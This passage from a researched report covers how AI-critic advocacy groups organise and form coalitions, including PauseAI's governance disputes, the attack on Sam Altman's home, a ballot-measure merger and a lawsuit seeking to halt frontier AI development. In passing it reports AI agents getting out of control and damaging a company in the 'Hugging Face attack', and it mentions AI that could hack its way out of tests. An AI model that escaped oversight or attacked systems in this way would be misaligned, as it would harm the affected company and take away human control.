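These studies address three different claims, so together they don't prove that "structure works". They offer modest evidence that formal rules help a group survive, decent evidence that teamwork among leaders makes a local group more effective, and almost no evidence on whether decentralised groups last longer than centralised ones.

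### PauseAI's federation

PauseAI calls itself a federation and describes its structure in a charter dated 26 March 2026 (PauseAI Global, 2026). Local groups are informal gatherings in a city or country. The national chapter's lead or the global organising director must approve a group before it appears on the website and gets access to PauseAI's resources. Chapters have shown that they can run long campaigns and maintain a core team, so they get more support and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

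PauseAI's global body is a Dutch foundation, and PauseAI's *Legal Information* says the three unpaid board members control the money it receives. Day to day, the chief executive is in charge of the budget and strategy, the organising director manages the national directors, and the communications director handles messaging, according to PauseAI's *Organization*. National groups typically have their own website, social media accounts and legal entity. PauseAI's *National Groups* says they can apply to the global body for small grants but encourages them to raise their own money. The British branch, in turn, organised PauseAI's February 2026 training conference in Brussels on behalf of the global body, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

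Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global body can revoke. They may add to the movement's values, public positions and code of conduct but not contradict them. In mid-2026 the global body was still taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. With that control, it could take away a chapter's followers as well as its name if the chapter changed its message.

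PauseAI US did not fit this design. According to an earlier PauseAI legal page, it registered as a non-profit corporation in California on 24 January 2024, about three weeks before the Dutch foundation meant to coordinate it, which dates from 13 February. It also has its own income. Its fundraising post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, gave a projected one-year budget of $440,000 and a staff of three, while the global body said it had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023.

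In the late summer of 2026, PauseAI's global body publicly disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, criticises people by name if they work for AI companies or, in her view, help them. In an interview on Shapira's podcast, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called a researcher who joined Anthropic a sellout. Fournes, the global chief executive, announced the break in an email to supporters, which said, "Attacking people's character is not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence." The email started a long argument on LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

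Even people who dislike Elmore's methods objected to that sentence. Several commenters replied that people decide whom to trust by judging character, and that a harmful act is good evidence about the person who did it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, thought the global body was right to be desperate to cut ties but did not endorse all its reasons. One supporter reported hesitating to join the British branch because Elmore's approach seemed to be PauseAI's own.

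Elmore argues that this is an emergency and that polite criticism is easy to ignore. She also thinks calling people out brings in donations and recruits. Her defenders added that somebody has to make working on dangerous AI socially unacceptable, and that milder groups benefit when someone else does it.

The break also showed how little the global body could do. It could publicly withdraw its support for Elmore, but PauseAI US kept its name, staff and money, and a few weeks later was taking volunteers to meet members of Congress. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore asks listeners to use the organisation's full name so that "nobody get confused". People are still likely to confuse the two organisations. A commenter on PauseAI's fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, had already warned that the public would credit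 or blame each for what the other did.

A shared name causes more problems once a movement's parts disagree than it does at the start. If the global body had owned the name and licensed it from the beginning, it could have withdrawn permission to use it by letter. But a central body with that power might also have suppressed a useful disagreement, and American volunteers who preferred Elmore's approach would have had to start again under another name.

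### Extinction Rebellion's mandates

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group launched in London in 2018, went further in dispersing authority. Anyone who accepts its ten principles, including nonviolence, can organise in its name without asking permission. Extinction Rebellion also tried to settle in advance the dispute that split the two PauseAIs, by including a principle that members avoid blaming and shaming individuals.

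Its British organisation uses what it calls a self-organising system. Each team has a mandate, a short written description of its purpose and duties. A team can act within its mandate without approval, though it should ask the people affected by a decision for advice. It can pass part of its mandate to a smaller team or to one person. It chooses one coordinator to look after its internal work and another to represent it in the wider team that gave it its mandate. Members who object to a proposal should say what harm it would do, and a plan need only be good enough to try.

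This structure is close to Freeman's first two remedies, because authority covers a stated task and comes from a known group of people. But members have to learn a fairly complicated system, which newcomers can find as hard to enter as a circle of friends.

A protest in October 2019 showed the problem with open permission. Activists climbed onto the roof of an Underground train at Canning Town in east London during the morning rush, and angry commuters dragged them off. Most members who answered an internal poll had opposed any action on the Underground, but the activists went ahead, and newspapers reported it as an Extinction Rebellion protest. No team had a mandate to stop them.

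A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Extinction Rebellion's British organisation had decided against flying drones near Heathrow airport, and members who wanted to do it went ahead as a separate group called Heathrow Pause. That partly protected Extinction Rebellion's name, though Roger Hallam, one of its co-founders, was involved. In November Hallam played down the Holocaust in an interview with a German newspaper. Extinction Rebellion's German branch said he was no longer welcome there, but it had no authority over his standing in Britain.

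| | PauseAI Global and its chapters | PauseAI US | Extinction Rebellion in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The Dutch board and chief executive control central funds; chapters also raise their own | Raises and spends its own | Teams with a finance mandate handle central donations; local groups raise their own |
| Name | A licence that the global body can revoke | Its own registered corporation | Open to anyone who accepts the ten principles |
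| Message | The communications director; chapters adapt it | Elmore and her staff | A media team speaks nationally; local groups speak for themselves |
| Discipline | A safeguarding contact, with penalties up to a permanent ban | Its own volunteer agreement | A team can withdraw a mandate but can't stop people from acting elsewhere |

Extinction Rebellion doesn't own its hourglass symbol. A London artist designed it years before the group adopted it, and lets people use it as long as they don't sell things with it.

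Extinction Rebellion's British organisation has lasted, in the sense that it still exists and holds protests. Former members who wanted more disruption founded Insulate Britain in 2021 and Just Stop Oil in 2022. At the end of 2022, Extinction Rebellion's British organisation announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It lost members in splits that might have wrecked a centralised party, but it could carry on because there was no central leadership for the dissenters to take over.

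### Which procedures matter most

Most advocacy groups are too small for a constitution with teams and sub-teams, but a few pages of rules would settle a lot of questions before anyone has a reason to fight over them.

Rules for joining come first, since all the other rules depend on knowing whom they cover. PauseAI is open on principle, so anyone can come to its meetings or post on its Discord chat server. This helps recruitment, but it also lets in people whom nobody knows. The organisation therefore needs to distinguish people who have an account from those who may act in its name, which it does by having members sign a code of conduct.

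Spending needs a simple rule, such as two signatures for any payment above a set amount. If Stop AI had had such a rule, Hall could have truthfully told Kirchner that he had no power to hand over the group's money.

An organisation can control what its spokespeople say only as far as their contracts or loyalties bind them. PauseAI's chapters are supposed to send local press requests to the national team and the most important ones to the global communications director. This rule helps with press requests but does little to stop a leader from posting an insult from a personal account, particularly if the leader believes that a founder's views are the organisation's views, as one LessWrong commenter said Elmore did.

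Rules on **conduct and expulsion** belong together because a group whose only penalty is expulsion tends to do nothing until it has to expel someone. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* lists seven possible responses, from an informal conversation to a permanent ban and, where appropriate, referral to the authorities. A safeguarding officer can suspend someone while looking into a complaint, but the code states that suspension is not a finding of fault. PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* requires the officer to give the accused a summary of the allegations and a fair chance to answer before formal action.

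The code is weakest on complaints about the people in charge. The officer may consult senior leaders before deciding, so complaints about those leaders or the officer are meant to go to an independent contact. The published version still lists that person's name as "to be confirmed", so a volunteer with a complaint about the chief executive can't tell from it whom to contact.

Succession at PauseAI depends on the board. A Dutch foundation has no members in the legal sense, so volunteers can't vote the board out, and PauseAI fails Freeman's second remedy. But if every new recruit had a vote, the people who joined in the September 2026 rush could have replaced the leadership before most of them had attended a meeting. Giving votes only to people who have been active for six months or so would address both problems, though somebody would have to keep a membership list up to date.

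**Record-keeping** is probably the most useful of these for oversight. An older page from PauseAI lists Discord for coordination, Google's software for documents, Trello for tasks and Airtable for managing teams. A volunteer looking for a decision from a year earlier might have had to search all four. PauseAI has since moved its decisions into one shared database, on the principle that anything not written down doesn't count. The same habit would help a watchdog group remember what OpenAI promised, but only if the group keeps OpenAI's documents as carefully as its own minutes.

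### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary device. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20. Goldman reports that he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted in the open forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI.

The fullest account of the first forum is PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The suspect had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. According to the statement, none contained an explicit call to violence, and he had no role in PauseAI and didn't take part in its events or campaigns. One post, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

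Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. He introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI says this exchange took place several months before the attack.

The joining rules helped the groups explain the suspect's involvement. PauseAI could say precisely what he had and hadn't done, and Elmore could add that he never got further in volunteer onboarding and that the Discord server did not belong to her organisation. Commentators who called him a PauseAI activist were using the term too loosely. If the groups had treated every account holder as a member, they would have found it much harder to distance themselves from him.

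The conduct rules also worked, in a narrow sense. PauseAI warned him over a doubtful message, and Stop AI told him that violent talk would get him removed. But a rule against violent talk can only keep the talk off the forum. Once he went quiet, Stop AI had no way of knowing what he was thinking. His question about its forum rules might have looked more worrying beside the message PauseAI had flagged, but neither group's account mentions sharing information with the other. Even together, the question and the message would have been weak grounds for calling the police, because many people ask about forum rules and campaigners tell one another it is "time to actually act" before a petition.

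PauseAI nearly destroyed evidence in a criminal case. After the attack, it banned the suspect, and a moderator started deleting his messages, as was routine after a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. The routine was harmless when used on spammers, but in this case it would also have looked like a cover-up. A sentence in the moderators' instructions telling them to save a copy before they delete anything would fix the problem.

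### Does alarming talk radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has followed both groups for years, thinks their moderation misses the problem. She told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore speaks about possible extinction and how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that if leaders keep saying everyone will soon die, somebody will eventually conclude that ordinary politics is too slow. She cites the lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025 as an earlier warning.

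Pointing to a code of conduct doesn't refute her argument. Both groups' rules govern what members do and how they talk about violence, but not how frightening the message may be. They could hardly limit that, because the danger of extinction is the reason PauseAI exists. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it to avoid upsetting unstable people would be irresponsible. But a campaigner can be honest about how uncertain the timing is and avoid suggesting that the listener is the last person who can prevent extinction.

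Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave Goldman a different view. He said people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, so he advises governments and companies to engage with critics of AI. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

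PauseAI makes a stronger claim, that peaceful groups prevent violence by giving frightened people something to do, and Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore said much the same. This is plausible for many volunteers but less convincing for this suspect, who had access to such a group for about two years and apparently never attended anything. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* later extended the argument from violence to how people treat each other, calling for an open, welcoming community that acts in good faith. The dispute with Elmore over character attacks is therefore somewhat connected to the fear of violence, even if the email to supporters explained the connection badly.

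Researchers on terrorism have good reason to be wary of both claims. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical acts, and stress that almost no one with extreme opinions does anything violent. That makes it very difficult to predict which forum member is dangerous. The rhetoric could still have played a part, since a message that is harmless to thousands of people could influence one. But the suspect's presence on two forums doesn't show that he got his ideas there, because he may have gone looking for people who already agreed with him.

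Evidence of what he read, and in what order, would help more than another exchange of statements. Some of that evidence is probably in the 34 messages that PauseAI's moderator had begun to delete.

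## Why do coalitions of AI critics hold together or split?

PauseAI and Stop AI both had to answer for the same forum user, even though the two groups had separated long before. Outsiders tend to see critics of AI as one movement, even when the groups don't speak to each other. The groups still have to choose whether to work together, which takes time and requires each to give up some of the credit and some control over what appears under its name.

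### What research on coalitions finds

The protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999 brought together unions, environmentalists and many other groups. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied both the failed and the successful attempts at alliance there. They distinguish an "event coalition", formed for a single protest, from an enduring one, whose members commit to working together over a long period. Groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem, but these weren't enough. Each group also had to expect some gain from pooling resources, and to trust its partners to keep their promises and help settle the inevitable quarrels.

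In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed research on how such alliances form and how long they last. They found that personal ties matter a great deal. Which organisations joined Win Without War, an American coalition against the invasion of Iraq, depended on past collaborations and on the connections of five key activists. "Bridge builders", people with contacts in several organisations, also helped environmental, labour and peace groups overcome class divisions. But feminist organisations never joined a strike by day-care workers in Berlin, partly because nobody inside those organisations had links to the strikers and could argue their case.

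A shared threat can bring together groups that normally avoid each other. Chapters of the National Organization for Women in Cleveland were divided along class lines until opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. But an alliance that depends on a threat can end when members think the threat has gone. After the Democrats won the White House in 2008, many Democrats left the American antiwar movement because they had seen Republican leadership as the problem, and the coalition dissolved even though the wars continued.

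Researchers disagree about how far allies need to share beliefs. In the late nineteenth century, three American groups with different motives campaigned together for clean food. Farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league appealed to women's role in the household. This variety helped to widen the coalition. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands, however, argued so much over strategy and wording that it struggled to mobilise people. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that a loose alliance can tolerate such differences, while one whose members meet often and plan events together needs more agreement. The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly recommends "coalitions of convenience" for quick mobilisation rather than long-term coordination.

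Money and staff help coalitions last, but they can also give one partner too much influence. A network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years with support staff from the unions, whose decline was one reason it collapsed. The Ogoni people of Nigeria won help from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International by emphasising pollution and economic exploitation and playing down their main aim, indigenous rights and autonomy.

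There is less evidence about decision rules. One coalition of unions and community groups held together partly because the community groups let the unions represent workers. An interfaith coalition required people who had acted on its behalf to answer questions from grass-roots supporters. Groups that make every decision collectively may find coalition work harder, presumably because their representatives can't agree to anything at a joint meeting without first consulting the rest of the group. Van Dyke and Amos say researchers still know too little about how a coalition's structure affects its survival.

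Many advocates recommend coalitions, but researchers know more about how coalitions start than about whether they succeed. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Maraam Dwidar found little evidence on whether, and how, working in coalition brings success, and then spent seven years studying 1,700 American advocacy coalitions.

### The California ballot measure

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents about media and technology, wanted stricter limits on the chatbots children use. In the autumn of 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill Common Sense had written, but signed another that required companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to AI. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure containing its stricter rules. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that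 closely followed the law the governor had signed.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed competing California ballot measures, and under the terms of each, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. Common Sense could therefore have won a majority and still lost to a weaker measure from a company with far more money. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reported that the two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the campaign. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said he wanted to protect children without confusing voters with competing measures.

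The merged text kept several of Common Sense's aims. It would have required developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent child-safety audits and stop their chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children. But Common Sense dropped its proposals to ban student smartphones in schools and to bar minors from using chatbots capable of erotic talk.

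Supporters needed about 875,000 signatures because the measure would have amended the state constitution. The figure of 546,651 in CalMatters' report is the threshold for an ordinary law. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the law the governor had signed, called the merger a breakthrough but thought legislators should address the issue. He objected that a constitutional amendment would set an unnecessarily high bar.

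In March more than two dozen groups signed a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), which also signed, described the others as child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations. The groups argued that the protections were too narrow, that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and that it would set a precedent for companies writing their own rules. They also argued that OpenAI's record should bar it from writing the rules. At least seven families had by then sued the company over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

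The two sides disagreed more about whether to accept OpenAI as a partner than about whether chatbots could hurt children. Common Sense could reasonably argue that a compromise with audits was better than losing to a measure without them. The letter's signatories were more worried about what OpenAI would gain, since a measure backed by a respected children's charity would be hard to oppose. Like the Ogoni with their foreign allies, Common Sense had fewer resources than its partner, got help and dropped some of its demands. Unlike the Ogoni, it was working with one of the companies it was trying to restrain.

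By September the argument had moved to the legislature. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in negotiations over a chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the sponsors formally withdrew the ballot measure or just stopped pursuing it, and how much the letter influenced them.

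The letter came from something close to an event coalition, with one demand for one company. People who wanted to ban companion chatbots for children could sign it alongside people who would have settled for stricter audits. A coalition is harder to hold together when it writes a law, because allies have to agree on the text, and EPIC already had its own model chatbot bill.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

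Critics of AI disagree about which harms to fight first. Some focus on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, dangerous chatbots and sexual images made from children's photographs. Others worry mainly about catastrophes, including engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

This dispute became bitter after the 2023 pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted people from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to hold companies responsible for what they were already doing. People on this side often distrust the companies' own warnings too, saying that a warning about an all-powerful AI is good advertising for the company that builds it. After one warning about threats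 to hospitals and water systems, J.B. Branch accused big technology companies, in a statement from Public Citizen, of crying for help over "dangers they helped create".

People focused on catastrophe reply that society can't wait for evidence of extinction before acting. Courts can compensate a family for a death and legislators can tighten a weak law, but nobody could repair a permanent loss of human control. People in this camp also point out that rules for today's chatbots may not restrain a more capable system that can hack its way out of a test. The strength of their case depends on how likely such a disaster is, which experts dispute, and on how much a campaign now could reduce the danger.

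Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms, using online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether the two causes compete for donations or legislators' time, which are more limited than public concern.

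AI critics with different priorities have worked together when they had a common opponent. In 2025, child-safety groups, consumer advocates and groups worried about AI catastrophe all opposed the industry's push for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Each stood to lose laws it cared about, so they didn't have to agree on which harm was worst.

Public Citizen shows how a group with many interests can work on both current harms and extinction risk. Its list of AI work from autumn 2025 includes a demand that OpenAI withdraw its Sora 2 video tool and an appeal to the federal government to stop using xAI's Grok over accuracy and bias. That December, Branch told Congress that the real question was whether AI would serve the public or a few powerful companies. A year later the group was in court over human extinction. Its complaint about unaccountable companies had hardly changed, but the Hugging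 Face attack had given it an example that mattered to critics concerned with either issue, because out-of-control systems had damaged a real company.

State officials have also combined the two concerns. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to children and information ChatGPT had allegedly given to school shooters. In the complaint, published by the Florida Attorney General, the state calls the danger a "public nuisance" and blames OpenAI's desire to win an AI arms race. The eight states that sued in October alleged that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times reports that they also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

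### Four plaintiffs and one lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which reprints the plaintiffs' press release, gives each group's reasons for joining. Like the clean-food campaigners, the groups wanted the same thing for different reasons. Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, said the protections it had spent years fighting for would be inadequate if companies lost control of AI. Irreplaceable talked about jobs, schools and household energy bills. Public Citizen objected to executives taking risks that the public would bear, and the Alliance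 for Secure AI objected to companies handing AI research over to AI.

They also don't have to agree on the odds of disaster, because the complaint quotes the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. The plaintiffs also cite a document Anthropic had filed with financial regulators two days earlier, which warned that a catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

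California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the nonprofits' complaint identifies five allegedly unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The plaintiffs say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. They also invoke California's policies on safe AI development and unauthorised access to computers. To counter the defence that nobody told the agents to attack anyone, they cite a state law that bars developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

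The request to stop something that doesn't exist yet is probably the hardest part. A court can act before a nuisance occurs, but judges generally want strong evidence that the harm is coming. The Hugging Face attack helps the plaintiffs because it has already happened, but it does less to show that every more capable model from all five companies would be a nuisance.

The four groups say they have standing, the right to bring the case, because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. A 2023 ruling lets organisations sue on this basis, which makes each group's history relevant. Public Citizen has worked on medicines, energy and other issues for 55 years, so it can point to projects that lost staff time to AI. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 to campaign about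 AI, so it would find it harder to show that it had diverted resources from other work. One plaintiff with standing is probably enough to keep the case going, so the newer groups may depend on the older ones.

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction. It would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that it would also prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight. To grant this, the court would need a way to measure capability, since a new model can be better at biology and worse at programming than its predecessor. The order would also have to specify whether "current" models include those a company has built but not released.

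Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the others did not immediately respond. OpenAI had answered Florida's earlier motion by saying that policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". That argument would be weaker against a suit that names five companies. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, and no ruling appears to have followed.

### Can a court timetable hold allies together?

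A lawsuit makes it harder for a group to leave a coalition quietly. A group can stop attending coalition meetings without announcing it, but a plaintiff who withdraws has to tell the court, and the companies' lawyers would notice. This gives the four groups some of the credible commitment that Levi and Murphy thought coalitions needed. Court deadlines also give them reasons to keep talking to each other after news coverage fades.

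Groups that share a lawyer have much less to negotiate. Platkin's firm can draft the legal papers while the other groups find witnesses or raise money, and they don't have to agree on a weekly campaign plan. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protests in which coalitions turned out more people when one organisation led the planning and others concentrated on mobilising. Although a court case differs from a protest, the same division of labour suits it.

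The lawsuit's timetable also creates problems for the coalition. A defendant in California can file a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiffs have no legal claim even if all their facts are true. If the judge agrees and dismisses the case, the coalition could lose its main joint project within months. Otherwise, the case could easily take more than two years. The companies could demand the plaintiffs' budgets and staff records to test the claim about diverted resources, which would be a heavy burden for a small group.

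A settlement offer would probably test the alliance more than delay would. If a company promised strict new protections for children but refused to stop training models, Heat Initiative's supporters might want to accept, while donors to the Alliance for Secure AI would have gained almost nothing. Van Dyke and Amos describe coalition members who struggle to satisfy both their partners and their own local supporters. The plaintiffs could reduce the risk of a split by agreeing now on what they would accept and who could reject an offer, but it isn't known whether they have.

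Politics could also divide the plaintiffs. Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and have stressed the need to regulate AI. Some plaintiffs may decide that lobbying is a better use of their money than a slow case, and some donors may think the danger has passed, as many antiwar Democrats did after 2008. A new law on children's chatbots could satisfy one plaintiff without meeting the others' demands.

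The court can therefore probably keep the four groups on one complaint for a while, but it doesn't make them work together on anything else. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also formed around an official decision, and it had to find other work once officials had made that decision.

### Moderate groups beside disruptive ones

One group's behaviour can affect how people see another, even without a formal alliance. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its "radical flank", might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look dangerous.

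*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this claim in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an invented activist group. The researchers separately varied whether its aims and its tactics were moderate or radical. In the versions with radical tactics, animal rights activists blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and climate activists threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel workers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

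| Average rating of the moderate group | After reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights experiment | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Support, climate experiment | 73.15 | 69.31 |
| Identification with the group, climate experiment | 59.02 | 53.78 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate experiment | 53.13 | 48.88 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the gain in support was small in both, about one-seventh of a standard deviation. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it used moderate ones. Radical aims had little effect on support for the moderate group, and radical tactics didn't reduce support for the wider cause.

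Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have favoured this result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to see. Over a longer period, they might have blurred the groups together. Nobody in the experiments tried to persuade them that the two groups were the same, which a company's publicist might do.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how radical protest affects support for a movement. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's week-long disruption of London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 485 and 455 people read invented newspaper articles about two protest movements. Radicals increased support for moderates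 in the first experiment, but in the second they only reduced support for themselves. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six earlier experiments, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement behind it.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI groups. If the 2022 results carry over, PauseAI may gain a little support when Stop AI blocks a door, even though PauseAI opposes such tactics. Its demand for a worldwide pause, which many people would call radical, might matter less than its volunteers' obedience to the law. But participants in the experiments saw two groups with different names and clear descriptions, while television viewers may see both groups only as "AI protesters".

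A moderate group that wants to benefit from the contrast with a disruptive one should tell reporters what it refuses to do before anyone else breaks the law. A formal alliance with the disruptive group would make those limits harder to explain. It could also drive away partners such as a children's charity, even if the public were slightly more sympathetic.

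## How did critics of OpenAI's restructuring keep watching after the deal?

EyesOnOpenAI formed to influence one official decision on OpenAI's restructuring, and a smaller effort, Not For Private Gain, had the same target. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Both efforts could have ended then, but they spent the following year checking the company against the terms of the deal.

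### Two petitions against one plan

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run its business. The non-profit that had controlled the company would turn to charitable work in health care, education and science. Two groups of critics petitioned the attorneys general about this plan in April 2025.

EyesOnOpenAI, the larger group, consisted of California non-profits, foundations and unions, and had links with the San Francisco Foundation, a local grantmaker. In August 2025 Encode still called it "newly-named", so the coalition had been lobbying for months before it had a name. Not For Private Gain brought together lawyers, AI experts and former OpenAI employees around an open letter. Page Hedley, one of the letter's main writers, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

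EyesOnOpenAI wanted an independent charity to hold OpenAI's charitable assets, which would have separated the charity from the company. Not For Private Gain wanted the existing charity to keep control of the company, so that someone without a duty to investors could stop a dangerous release. The two groups could still work together because the December plan satisfied neither.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again a week later, because the new plan still removed the caps on investors' profits. Under the old structure, any profit above those caps would have gone to the non-profit. In August the two groups and The Midas Project sent OpenAI their joint letter. Its seven questions covered the profit caps, the directors' financial conflicts and the control of artificial general intelligence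 (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### Why charity law gave them a regulator

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors waste its money, and the people it exists to help are often too many to sue on their own behalf. OpenAI's non-profit, for example, exists to benefit all of humanity. American states therefore make the attorney general the public's representative, who can demand a charity's records and take its directors to court if they use its assets for anything other than its charitable purpose. OpenAI had incorporated in Delaware and kept its headquarters and assets in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states.

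Critics of Google or Meta have nobody equivalent to write to, because those companies were never charities. The same goes for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation but has no parent charity.

The December 2024 plan would have ended much of this supervision, because attorneys general supervise charities but not public benefit corporations. If a Delaware public benefit corporation neglects its public purpose, only its shareholders can sue, and they may not object. Once the non-profit became a minority shareholder without control, the two officials could have supervised its grants but not the company that trained the models. The petitioners were therefore asking the officials to keep a power they already held, which is easier than asking for a new one.

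### What the attorneys general obtained

The two officials secured 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a similar statement from Delaware. Four lawyers and organisers from Not For Private Gain compared the result with the original plan and with the structure OpenAI had used since 2019 in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The table below summarises their comparison.

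| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit controls the company | Yes, including its management | No | It approves safety and security decisions and appoints the directors |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI must stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a published principle |
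| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, and must ignore what those decisions would cost investors. The non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

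Readers of the deal's headline terms could miss its weaknesses. In October 2025 the non-profit and the company had the same directors, with one exception, so the non-profit's directors mostly supervise themselves. Shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed over caution.

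The group considered the restructuring "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but found the outcome substantially better than the first proposal. In 2026 it called the restructuring a major loss for the public. These judgements are consistent because the deal left the public with less than it had in 2019 but more than it would have had under the December plan.

The terms also gave the critics something to check, which the 2023 pause letter had not done. Under them, the officials meet with senior company executives at least every quarter and with a committee of the non-profit's board twice a year. The public gets a report at least once a year.

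### The first nine months

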